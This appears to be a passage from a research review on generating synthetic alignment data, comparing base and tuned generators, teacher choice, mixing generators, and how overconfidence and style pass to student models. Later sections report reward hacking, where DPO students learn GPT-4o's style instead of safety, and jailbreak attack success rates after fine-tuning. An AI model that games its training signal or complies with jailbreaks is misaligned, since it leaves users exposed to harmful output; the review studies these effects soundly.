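A base model's output can resemble human text much more closely than a tuned model's without being better training data. In *EPSVec*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated substitutes for private documents, such as customer reviews, that a company could share without exposing anyone's data. Their method adjusts the generator's internal activations to make its output more like the real documents. They ran it on the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained a small classifier on the output, and tested the classifier on real text.

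The base model's texts resembled the real ones far more closely on all four datasets. For film reviews, the base model scored 72.3 on MAUVE, which measures how closely one collection of texts resembles another, and the tuned model scored 8.4. But training on the base model's data made the classifier clearly more accurate only for business reviews (83.8% against 75.8%). For film reviews, biology abstracts and peer reviews, the tuned model's data worked as well or slightly better.

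Sorting reviews into positive and negative is easy enough that a student model can presumably learn it from stereotyped examples. The tuned model's film reviews were stereotyped. They opened in fewer ways than real reviews, and a judge model rated them as better written. A classifier trained on real reviews sorted them almost perfectly because they were so plainly positive or negative, whereas real reviewers often have mixed feelings. If a tuned model writes moral dilemmas the same way, the hard cases will be missing, and a test made of easy cases wouldn't reveal that.

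### Preference pairs from a base model

None of the tasks so far involves alignment data in the full sense. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same student model on alignment data from a base model and from its tuned version, then compared the results. The 2022 test with GPT-3 is still the closest, but it used instruction data and much older models. There is, however, some work on using base models to write preference pairs.

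*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used base LLaMA models to write pairs of responses for training an assistant to be harmless, to be helpful, or to outline stories. The usual method, which the paper calls RLAIF, samples two responses to the same prompt and has a model judge which is better, as in *Constitutional AI*. With a weak base model, the two responses are often equally bad, so the label is mostly noise. In one example, both responses help a user spread a damaging claim about someone, but the model still gives one of them a 58% chance of being better.

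Yang and colleagues instead sampled each response in a pair from a different prompt. One prompt described the assistant as harmless, for example, and the other as harmful, with the rest of the wording as similar as possible. The response to the first prompt was automatically labeled as preferred. They trained a preference model on the pairs, then tuned base LLaMA 7B with reinforcement learning.

When the 7B model wrote the pairs, human raters preferred the resulting assistant to one trained with RLAIF, with average ratings of 5.62 against 3.38 for harmlessness and 5.88 against 3.12 for helpfulness. When a 30B model wrote them, the advantage shrank to 4.71 against 4.29 for harmlessness and 4.51 against 4.49 for helpfulness. So base models can write pairs good enough to train an assistant, and contrasting prompts help most when the model is too weak to judge its own responses. The main comparison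 had no tuned generator, so it doesn't show whether a base or a tuned model would have produced better data.

Labels that follow from the prompt also avoid overconfident probabilities, but every pair then counts as a certain preference, even if the "harmless" response turned out no better than the other one. In AlignEZ, the method from *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), a base model first describes how a helpful and a harmful agent would each behave for a given request, and then answers the request as each of them. The researchers discard pairs whose two answers are too similar.

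A separate reward model scored the supposedly helpful answer higher in 55.8% to 71.8% of pairs, depending on the model and the task, where chance would give about 50%. If the reward model's scores are correct, 28% to 44% of these pairs would have wrong or meaningless labels when used as ordinary preference data. Tuning with a small β can turn even a moderate preference into near certainty, so errors at this rate could do real damage.

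AlignEZ tolerates the noise because it uses the whole set of pairs to find directions in the model's internal activations that separate helpful answers from harmful ones, rather than training on individual pairs. It then shifts the activations along those directions while the model is answering. The modified model gave better responses than the unmodified base model in 14 of 16 tests, and its win rate exceeded its loss rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

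Adila and colleagues also looked at whether more pairs would help. As the number grew, the pairs became less varied, the helpful answers scored lower, and the difference between helpful and harmful answers shrank. They conclude that generating such data at scale for methods like DPO would probably backfire. This suggests that a base model's variety is limited, although they tested only one way of prompting it.

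### Prompts and simulated users

Base models look more promising for generating prompts than for any other kind of alignment data. GPT-3's tasks lowered the student's score by only 4.5 points, and the tests of poems and random numbers suggest that base models repeat themselves less. Recent work on user simulators complicates this picture. These models play the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test an assistant without recruiting people.

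In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write users' messages, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Models that started as base models predicted what users would write better than those that started as tuned ones. The researchers suspect that training on synthetic assistant data moves a model away from the way people write. On a measure of how rarely two opening messages share words, their fine-tuned 8B model scored 94.6%, close to real users' 94.0%, while GPT-4o playing a user scored 74.4%.

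Without the fine-tuning, though, the base model was worse than the tuned one at predicting users' messages. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Given a short description of what the user wanted, the base 8B model had a perplexity of 48 on WildChat messages, compared with 21 for its tuned version and 4 for the fine-tuned simulator. A base model may contain the full range of users' writing, but a description of the task isn't enough to make it draw on that range.

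Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested the effect on real users. They used reinforcement learning to train a small assistant in conversation with different simulators, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. Training with a tuned model told to act like a user made no measurable difference, as the trained assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one. When they fine-tuned the same model on real users' messages before using it as the simulator, the win rate rose to 58.1%.

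In a separate test on real requests, the fine-tuned simulator had the largest advantage in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in maths and coding. Giving the role-playing model personas closed about half the gap, but using a larger one did not help.

This is the most direct evidence that a tuned model's narrow portrayal of users can spoil alignment training. Both simulators started from a tuned model, so the result isn't evidence for using base models. Fine-tuning on human messages was enough to fix the problem, and for someone with a good collection of real prompts, it may be more practical than prompting a base model.

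### What a base model costs to use

The most obvious drawback of base-model data is that it needs filtering. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model reproduces whatever patterns were in its training data, which often results in misinformation and toxic text. A developer generating responses or documents therefore needs to filter or revise the output, which will also remove some of its variety. The same tendency is useful for generating prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, or the rejected responses in preference pairs.

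Prompting by example also takes more work than giving instructions. A tuned model's output can be changed by adding a sentence to its instructions, but a base model needs new examples, and the choice of examples matters a lot. In one of Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests, the base model saw two sample film reviews in its prompt. When the samples resembled the real reviews, the student's accuracy averaged 86.3% and varied by less than one point between runs. When the samples were chosen without reference to the real reviews, accuracy averaged 73.9% and varied by almost ten points. The researchers describe base models as harder to stabilise, and they also used a small tuned model to remove low-quality texts.

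Using a base model also depends on which ones are available. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), davinci-002 was the last available model of its OpenAI family that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning. Some developers of open models still release base versions, such as the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. But nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained partly on other models' output, in which case they may already have some of the habits of tuned models.

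The strongest models are often available only in tuned form, so choosing a base model can mean choosing a weaker one. The maths results from BARE suggest that a model's strength matters less for writing drafts than for revising them. A student trained on drafts from an 8B base model, revised by GPT-4o, scored 32.8%, while one trained on drafts from a 70B base model, revised by that model's tuned version, scored 29.8%. If that holds for other kinds of data, a developer could use a small, open base model to write drafts and spend most of the budget on the tuned model that revises them.

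## Which tuned model should write the responses, and should there be several?

A stronger tuned model often writes better responses for a student to imitate, but there are many exceptions, especially when the student is small. Using several generators can help the student keep more of the range of human writing. In preference pairs, though, mixing generators can harm training, because the student may learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of what makes one response better than the other.

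### When the larger model teaches worse

Developers often have the strongest model available write the responses. Meta, for example, used Llama 3.1 405B to write training responses for its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice. The researchers had 20 tuned models from seven families each answer 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. They scored each fine-tuned model by its average win rate on two chat benchmarks, where a GPT model compares the fine-tuned model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4.

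In several model families, a larger model's responses were worse training data than a smaller one's. Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B for almost every student model, Llama 3.1 70B beat the 405B version, and Qwen2 7B beat Qwen2 72B. But Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 9B were the two best generators overall, so size doesn't reliably predict how good a generator will be.

Generators from the student's own family had an advantage. The base version of Gemma 2 2B learned more from its own tuned version than from any other generator, including larger ones. This result has little practical use, since anyone who has the tuned version doesn't need to train it again, but it suggests that students learn more easily from familiar text.

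GPT-4 came last in a separate comparison with six open models. The student trained on its responses scored 5.7, while those trained on the open models' responses scored 8.6 to 16.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges prefer longer ones. Length may not fully explain the result, because GPT-4 also came last on the benchmark that corrects for it (6.6%, against at least 9.5% for the others). This is still weak evidence that open models write better alignment data, because the judges could have other stylistic preferences and GPT-4 was older than the open models.

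The choice of generator mattered more than filtering its output. When Xu and colleagues sampled five responses per instruction from Gemma 2 9B and kept the one a reward model scored highest, the student models gained less than one point over ordinary sampling.

### Adjusting quality for compatibility

Xu and colleagues explain the reversals by compatibility, or how probable the student already finds the generator's responses. They propose a compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) for choosing a generator without training a student on each one's data:

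$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}.$$

Here r is the average score a reward model gives the responses, and L is the student's average loss on them before training, which is low when the text is familiar. The coefficient β, set to 3 in the paper, controls how much a high loss lowers CAR. Suppose generator A has a reward of 2.0 and a loss of 0.5, and generator B has a reward of 2.2 and a loss of 0.7. CAR is 2.0/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80 for A and 2.2/(1 + 3 × 0.7) = 0.71 for B, so A is the better choice even though its responses have a lower reward.

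Averaged over the five students, the rank correlation between CAR and the students' results was 0.89. The same reward model reached 0.87 without the compatibility adjustment, so the adjustment added very little. Two other reward models reached only 0.57 and 0.80 without it. For a developer who uses this method, choosing a good reward model probably matters more than the adjustment.

### Does problem-solving skill predict generating skill?

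*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark that ranks models by how much a student model improves when trained on their data. Six tuned models each wrote new examples from a few seeds, answered a fixed set of instructions, and improved existing examples. Each model produced 10,000 examples per task in each of three domains: maths, code and instruction following.

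The student was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its result is the share of the gap to Meta's own tuned version that the data closed:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\mathrm{trained}} - s_{\mathrm{base}}}{s_{\mathrm{Meta}} - s_{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

If the base model scores 40, Meta's version 80 and the student 50, the "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is 25%. A negative value means training on the data made the model worse.

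| Generator | Problem-solving score | New examples | Responses only | Improved examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8% | 35.2% | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1% | 28.8% | 17.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 25.3% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.1% | 24.0% | −0.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 24.9% | 21.5% | −4.1% | 14.1% |
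| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 22.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that problem-solving skill doesn't strongly predict generating skill. But with only six models, their test could easily miss a moderate relationship, and the first and last columns of the table correlate at about 0.5. For responses alone, the generators' average results follow the same order as their problem-solving scores.

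Most of the surprises come from the other two jobs. For instance, new coding examples from Llama 3.1 8B closed 56% of the gap, while those from the 405B model closed only 13%. The order for responses also doesn't always hold within a single subject. On code, Llama 3.1 70B's responses closed 37% of the gap, compared with 29% for GPT-4o's.

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the results from the data itself, combining measures such as response quality, perplexity under the student, difficulty and variety. Together, these explained only about a third of the differences, though problem-solving skill alone explained less than a tenth across the individual settings.

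### Later results on stronger teachers

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found a similar pattern for reasoning traces in maths. They trained five base models as students on traces from 11 generators, using the same 5,000 problems each time. On average, the students' results had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the generator's own skill and 0.49 with how familiar the traces were to the student.

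Three of the five student models scored 3.7 to 6.1 points higher when trained on traces from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 Thinking than on traces from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The other two scored about the same with either. All three that did better with the Qwen3 traces were Qwen models, so the shared model family may explain part of the advantage.

Yang and colleagues argue that the most familiar text isn't ideal either, because it contains little that the student doesn't already know. They look for text that the student would be unlikely to write but whose tokens still rank high among its options. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

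$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{rank}_k, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k},$$

where p is the probability the student gives each token and rank is the token's position in the student's list of candidates. Lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.10 that ranks second would contribute a ratio of 2/2.30 = 0.87. An obvious token with a probability of 0.50 that ranks first has a ratio of 1.44, and an alien one with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 60 has a ratio of 8.7.

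This ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, and 200 traces per generator were enough to estimate the ratio. But the correlation fell to 0.70 when ranks were capped at 50 instead of 100. Yang and colleagues tested the ratio only on maths data, so its value for choosing ordinary alignment responses is unknown.

Other recent evidence favours strong generators. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, fine-tuned the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on responses from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The gain rose steadily with the generator's strength, and only generators stronger than the Tülu model improved it.

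Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that a stronger teacher didn't help its small models in pretraining but did help in post-training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) likewise found that strengthening a teacher can make the student worse in pretraining. Mistral also got better results from a preference-tuned teacher than from one with only SFT. This counts against using an SFT checkpoint for its greater variety, although Mistral compared benchmark scores, not the variety of the student's output. Mistral's students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than sampled text.

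The disagreement is probably due in part to the students. Xu and colleagues used small base models, whereas Geng and colleagues used a larger model that had already gone through SFT. The tests also differed. One paper used model judges to compare chat responses, and the other used mostly benchmarks with checkable answers. A strong generator seems a sensible default, but a developer with a small student should try a mid-sized one from the same family before generating the full dataset.

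### Several sources for responses

Using several models to write the responses is a way to avoid depending on one model's habits. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* with about 13,500 everyday questions from Dolly, a dataset whose original answers people wrote. They took the already tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and fine-tuned them further on the human answers, on answers from one Llama 3.1 model, or on a mixture of answers from four models of similar size, including that Llama model.

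They measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, in two ways. The first is the original model's perplexity on the student's output, where a higher value suggests that the student has moved beyond the original model's most typical text. The second is the student's perplexity on new human answers, where a lower value means that it has kept more of the human range. Where the table gives three numbers, they are for small, medium and large generators.

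| Fine-tuning data | Student's output, 8B | Student's output, 70B | Human text, 8B | Human text, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.27 / 1.15 / 1.17 | 11.04 | 6.88 / 5.86 / 5.71 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.38 / 1.26 / 1.42 | 6.88 | 5.11 / 4.42 / 4.86 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 | 4.34 | 3.68 |

The results for human text are the better evidence. Data from one model made the 8B student worse at predicting human answers, while data from four models made it better than before training. The results for the student's own output are less convincing, because a Llama model will assign low probability to the output of a student that imitates Qwen or Gemma, whether or not that output has become more varied.

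The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of using several sources. The single source was always a Llama 3.1 model, and for the 8B student it was the same model as the student. The mixture could have helped because it had four sources or because three of them were unfamiliar to the student. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate source diversity from the effects of mixing different styles.

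They also found no significant difference in how much the students' outputs varied in meaning. Their measure compares answers to different questions, though, so a model that always gives the same answer to a given question could still score well. The study supports the advice from the Olmo 3 comparison not to rely on one or two generators, but it doesn't show that a student trained on four will express more points of view on the same question.

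When several teachers disagree, the developer also needs a way to choose between them. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) studies a method in which the student writes the text and a teacher corrects its probabilities token by token. Using whichever teacher was most confident sometimes made the student more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts. Choosing by confidence can also mean the student learns from a teacher that is confidently wrong, which is a risk with overconfident tuned models.

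### Preference pairs from several models

Mixing generators of preference data can make a student less safe. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, then trained them with DPO on preference pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts. Only the source of the pairs differed. The attack success rate in the table is the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the student's response the worst safety rating.

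| Preferred and rejected responses | Average attack success | Range across students |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the student's | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's response over the student's | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response over the student's | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
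| Best and worst of the student's own responses | 14% | 1–29% |

The difference between 54% and 14% reflects both which model generated the responses and how the better response was chosen. In the GPT-4o pairs, GPT-4o's response always counted as better, whereas a reward model chose the best and worst of the student's own responses. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because a reward model chose the responses in both. Using 11 models instead of the student alone raised the average from 14% to 22%, and the rate was higher for all six students.

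Even this smaller difference depends on the measure. A cruder test counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases. By that test, the average attack success rate was 54% for students trained on their own responses and 36% for those trained on pairs from 11 models. The first group apparently used standard refusal phrases less often but gave fewer answers that GPT-4o judged to be seriously harmful. GPT-4o's rating is probably the more relevant measure, but the advantage of the student's own responses is less certain than the main results suggest.

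Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of the GPT-4o pairs to a form of reward hacking. A linear classifier could tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. Because the loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens, a student can lower it by favouring GPT-4o's style without learning anything about safety. With the student's own pairs, the preferred and rejected responses overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

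They couldn't identify the stylistic cue. One student trained on the pairs with human-chosen responses had an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average length of the two groups, 60% after they removed formatting quirks, and 53% after they matched relevance. Pairs that were too hard to tell apart also gave poor results, presumably because they contained too little information about safety. General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, since each student's average score was nearly the same whatever the source of the pairs.

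Mistral's recipe for Ministral 3 avoids this cue by sampling both responses from the student during training. A separate reward model estimates the probability that each response is better. Mistral calibrates these probabilities by adjusting the reward model's temperature, then uses them in the DPO loss so that a slight preference doesn't count as a certain one. The recipe worked significantly better than training on a fixed set of pairs.

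### Learning from the gap within a pair

Geng and colleagues found that both responses in a preference pair can be mediocre, as long as one is clearly better. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction following. Training it on the official Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Training it instead on pairs with Qwen 2.5 3B's response as the preferred one and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as the rejected one, without a judge, raised it to 63.4, although the 3B model itself scored only 57.5.

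SFT on the preferred responses didn't produce this benefit. In an earlier test with responses from weak, older models, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

They show the mechanism with a simple goal, changing the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the student copied them. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data, because the student learned the direction of the difference. DPO on pairs where both responses had three headings barely changed the average. The danger is that the student will exaggerate any consistent difference, including one the developer didn't intend.

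Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear classifiers. Represent the two teachers and the correct classifier as vectors of length 1, $\theta_c$, $\theta_r$ and $\theta^*$. If the better teacher has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the correct classifier and the worse one 0.3, then

$$(\theta_c - \theta_r) \cdot \theta^* = 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2.$$

Training towards the better teacher and away from the worse one therefore moves a student in a partly correct direction, even if the student's similarity is already 0.8. The difference between the teachers also contains their errors, but with many dimensions these are usually almost unrelated to the student's errors. The student improves if training stops before it learns too many of the teachers' errors.

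Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap should be by training the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the student's own, making them better hardly helped.

DPO made the student worse, however, when Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the preferred responses and the 32B or 14B version wrote the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught the student to avoid responses better than its own.

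### Imitation data and preference pairs

Considering imitation data and preference pairs separately resolves much of the conflict over using several generators. In SFT, the student copies every response, so several sources give it a wider range to copy, and it gains nothing by telling them apart. In DPO, the student learns from the difference between two responses, so if one model always writes the better response, the student also learns that model's style.

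This may also be why Geng and colleagues' pairs worked even though two different models wrote them. Both models came from the Qwen 2.5 family and probably had a similar style, so more of the difference between their responses was in quality. But Geng and colleagues' main benchmarks measured ability, and general benchmarks failed to reveal the safety problem in the pairs that Wang and colleagues tested. Pairs built this way therefore need a separate test for harmful responses.

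Schaffelder and Gatt found that mixed sources can reduce safety in SFT too, so separating the two kinds of data doesn't resolve the whole conflict. They gave the 70B student harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing. Before fine-tuning, it gave a seriously harmful response 14% of the time. After training on data from large generators, the figure was 30% with one source and 51% with four. With medium-sized generators, it was 22% with one source and 29% with four, but with small generators, it was higher with one source (64%) than with four (40%). The training questions were ordinary, so the student became less safe without seeing any harmful examples. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about when to refuse.

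It therefore makes sense to use several strong generators for responses that a student will imitate, and then to retest the student's refusals. For preference pairs about safety, the evidence better supports using the student's own responses, labelled by a separate reward model, though these can't teach behaviour that the student never produces. A developer who wants more variety in the pairs could use different generators for different prompts but take both responses to each prompt from the same model, so that stylistic differences between generators don't reveal the label.

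## Do a generator's distortions pass to later models?

A student model usually picks up its generator's overconfidence and style after one round of training, though rarely exactly. Over many generations the distortions can compound, depending mostly on how much human text stays in the training data. For a single generation, there is good evidence that style and numerically stated confidence pass to the student. There is much less evidence about points of view, which these experiments didn't measure.

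### A teacher that has seen the answer

A generator can make its student overconfident even if the generator itself is well calibrated. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use self-distillation to explain why. In this method, one model acts as both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees extra evidence, such as an expert's solution. The student writes a response that ends with a stated confidence. Both versions assign probabilities to each token in the response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

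Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on its own and 95% of the time with a solution in view. A teacher that states 95% confidence is then perfectly calibrated, but a student that copies the 95% is not, because it has to answer without the solution. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it also sees evidence z. If the evidence helps on average, then

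$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)\bigr] > 0,$$

and the student learns a confidence that is too high by that amount. Training also raises the student's accuracy, of course, but usually not all the way to the teacher's.

The table shows average stated confidence and accuracy for two tuned models on science questions and on tasks that involve calling software tools. In the middle column, the teacher saw expert demonstrations. The last column shows a repair, which the next paragraphs describe.

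| Model and task | Before training | After self-distillation | After the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, science | 90% sure, 31% right | 97% sure, 49% right | 38% sure, 50% right |
| Qwen3 8B, tools | 97% sure, 65% right | 99.6% sure, 68% right | 70% sure, 71% right |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 83% sure, 34% right | 88% sure, 45% right | 53% sure, 45% right |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 91% sure, 54% right | 98% sure, 68% right | 89% sure, 72% right |

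In Zhang and colleagues' results, self-distillation raised confidence in every row, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed. The same is true of a second self-distillation method they tested. These figures show a milder effect than the worsening overconfidence they describe. The better evidence of harm is that confidence can stop helping to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3 on the tool tasks, the chance that a correct answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%. This measure also fell for Olmo 3 on science, but it rose in the other two cases.

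For the repair, the researchers had the student answer each question several times and replaced the stated confidence in the training text with the share of answers that were right. Eight attempts per question were enough. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all four cases, for example from 0.429 to 0.176 for Olmo 3 on science, and accuracy either stayed about the same or improved.

Developers can create the same imbalance when they generate ordinary alignment data. Shi and colleagues, for instance, gave their generators technical documents to draw on. A student trained on the answers without the documents would presumably learn to sound as confident as a model that had read them. A generator that knows more than the student should have the same effect. Checking that the generator is calibrated is therefore not enough, because the student's confidence has to match its own accuracy.

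### Whole distributions and top answers

What a student inherits also depends on how much of the generator's distribution it gets to see. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, define the two main options. With ordinary text, the target at each position is the one token that came next. In distillation proper, the target is the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If p_T is the teacher's distribution and p_S the student's, the two losses are

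$$L_{\mathrm{text}} = -\log p_S(y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{full}} = -\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a),$$

where y is the token in the text and a runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a teacher assigns 70% probability to "yes" and 30% to "no" on a certain kind of question. The second loss is lowest when the student assigns the same probabilities. If the developer instead samples one answer to each of 1,000 such questions, about 700 will be "yes", and the student can still learn the proportion. But if the developer keeps only the teacher's most likely answer to each question, all 1,000 will be "yes", and the student will be overconfident even if the teacher was calibrated.

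Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, describes an early case of keeping only the top answer. In 2016, researchers approximated a teacher's distribution over whole texts with one high-probability text per prompt, because nobody can sum over every possible text. Sampling at a low temperature also shifts probability toward the top answer, but less completely. At a temperature of 0.7, the teacher's 70% becomes 77%.

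Learning the full distribution doesn't help if tuning has distorted it. If tuning had raised a probability from 70% to 89%, the student would learn 89%. Distillation often includes a temperature, but the standard formula applies it to both the teacher and the student, so the student's loss is still lowest when it matches the teacher's original probabilities. To correct the overconfidence, the developer would have to flatten only the teacher's distribution.

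In practice, students don't match their teachers exactly. Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text and found that the divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. Some students outperformed their teachers. The study covered pretraining, so its results don't show how closely a student copies a tuned teacher's behavior.

### Students copy the confidence in their data

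In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test of inherited overconfidence. They had the tuned version of Qwen3 14B answer trivia questions with written reasoning and a stated confidence from 1 to 100, then trained the base version on 10,000 of these responses. In some runs they kept the original confidence, and in others they replaced it with a better estimate and changed nothing else.

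One estimate was the share of the model's sampled answers that agreed with the given answer. Another was the share that were correct. A third came from a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's internal state just before it answers to estimate the chance that the answer is right. In one response, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the researchers replaced both mentions of 85 with 66.

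| Source of the confidence in the training data | ECE, trivia | ECE, other factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the tuned model itself) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| The tuned model's stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of answers that agree | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The student trained on unaltered responses was almost as badly calibrated as the tuned model that wrote them, although it had started as a base model. Replacing the stated confidence in those responses with the probe's estimate, with no other change, cut the student's calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.522 to 0.129 and barely affected its accuracy. Giving the final confidence score extra weight in training lowered the error to the 0.113 in the table. The drop to 0.129 is strong evidence that the student learned its overconfidence from the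 data, but not complete proof, because Xi and colleagues don't report how the base model stated its confidence before training.

Students also copied more specific errors. On 13.4% of the questions, the share of agreeing answers was far below the probe's estimate, and that share understated the model's true accuracy by 38 points. The student trained on it also underestimated accuracy on these questions.

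Labels based on the share of correct answers estimated the model's accuracy on each training question more closely than the probe's did, but a student trained on them had twice the error on unfamiliar questions as one trained on the probe's. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn confidence labels that reflect something in its own internal state, but can only memorise other labels question by question.

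Overwriting a confidence number may make it contradict the wording around it. "Definitely true" next to a confidence of 35 would teach the student to contradict itself, so the researchers used another model to discard such responses. Most alignment data contains no number to overwrite. The method also can't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. When Qwen3 gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, every source of confidence stayed between 65% and 89%.

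### Style and taste

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) tested which other traits pass from a generator to later models. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B on answers that either Llama 2 7B or Mixtral had written to the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. The prompts were neutral, and the trained models' scores on general benchmarks mostly changed little. But their vocabulary variety changed by up to 16%, and their average response length more than doubled in some cases.

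However, the students often didn't become more like their teacher. Response length more than doubled both when Llama 2 7B trained on Mixtral's answers and when Mixtral trained on Llama's, so the two students can't both have been copying a wordier model. A measure of social bias sometimes fell even when the teacher was more biased than the student. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings, but the students may have lost earlier safety training rather than picked up toxicity from the teacher. Models trained on their own answers changed less than the others.

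Generators' preferences passed to students more predictably. Shimabucoro and colleagues had the students judge pairs of answers before and after training. After training on Llama 2 7B's answers, Mixtral chose answers from the Llama family 4.4 percentage points more often, and its agreement with human judges fell from 67% to 57%. After training on Mixtral's answers, Llama 2 7B agreed with people 4.6 points more often. The model a student started from still affected its judgments more than the training data did. Even so, a developer who trains a model on one generator's text and later uses that model to label preference pairs will probably pass some of the generator's preferences to the model trained on those labels.

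The largest measured loss of variety in one generation comes from *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), by the team that studied the Olmo 3 checkpoints. They trained base models to summarise news articles. In some runs, the student, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, learned from summaries written by journalists. In others, it learned from summaries written by a tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and preference tuning always treated that model's summary as better than the human one. The win rate is how often GPT-5 nano preferred the student's summary to the human one.

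| Training | Win rate | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human summaries | 54.9% | 0.30 |
| SFT on the tuned model's summaries | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then DPO, on the tuned model's data | 78.5% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on the tuned model's data | 80.2% | 0.25 |

With the tuned model's summaries, the win rate rose by 28 points and variety fell by three quarters. Karouzos and colleagues also found that about 10% of the DPO student's summaries followed a template, which began "The article discusses" and went on to describe what "the author" argues or advises. The template appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and 0.2% of the human ones, so the student had copied it at almost the teacher's rate. The student used it for articles on subjects as different as food fads, a Greek island and football.

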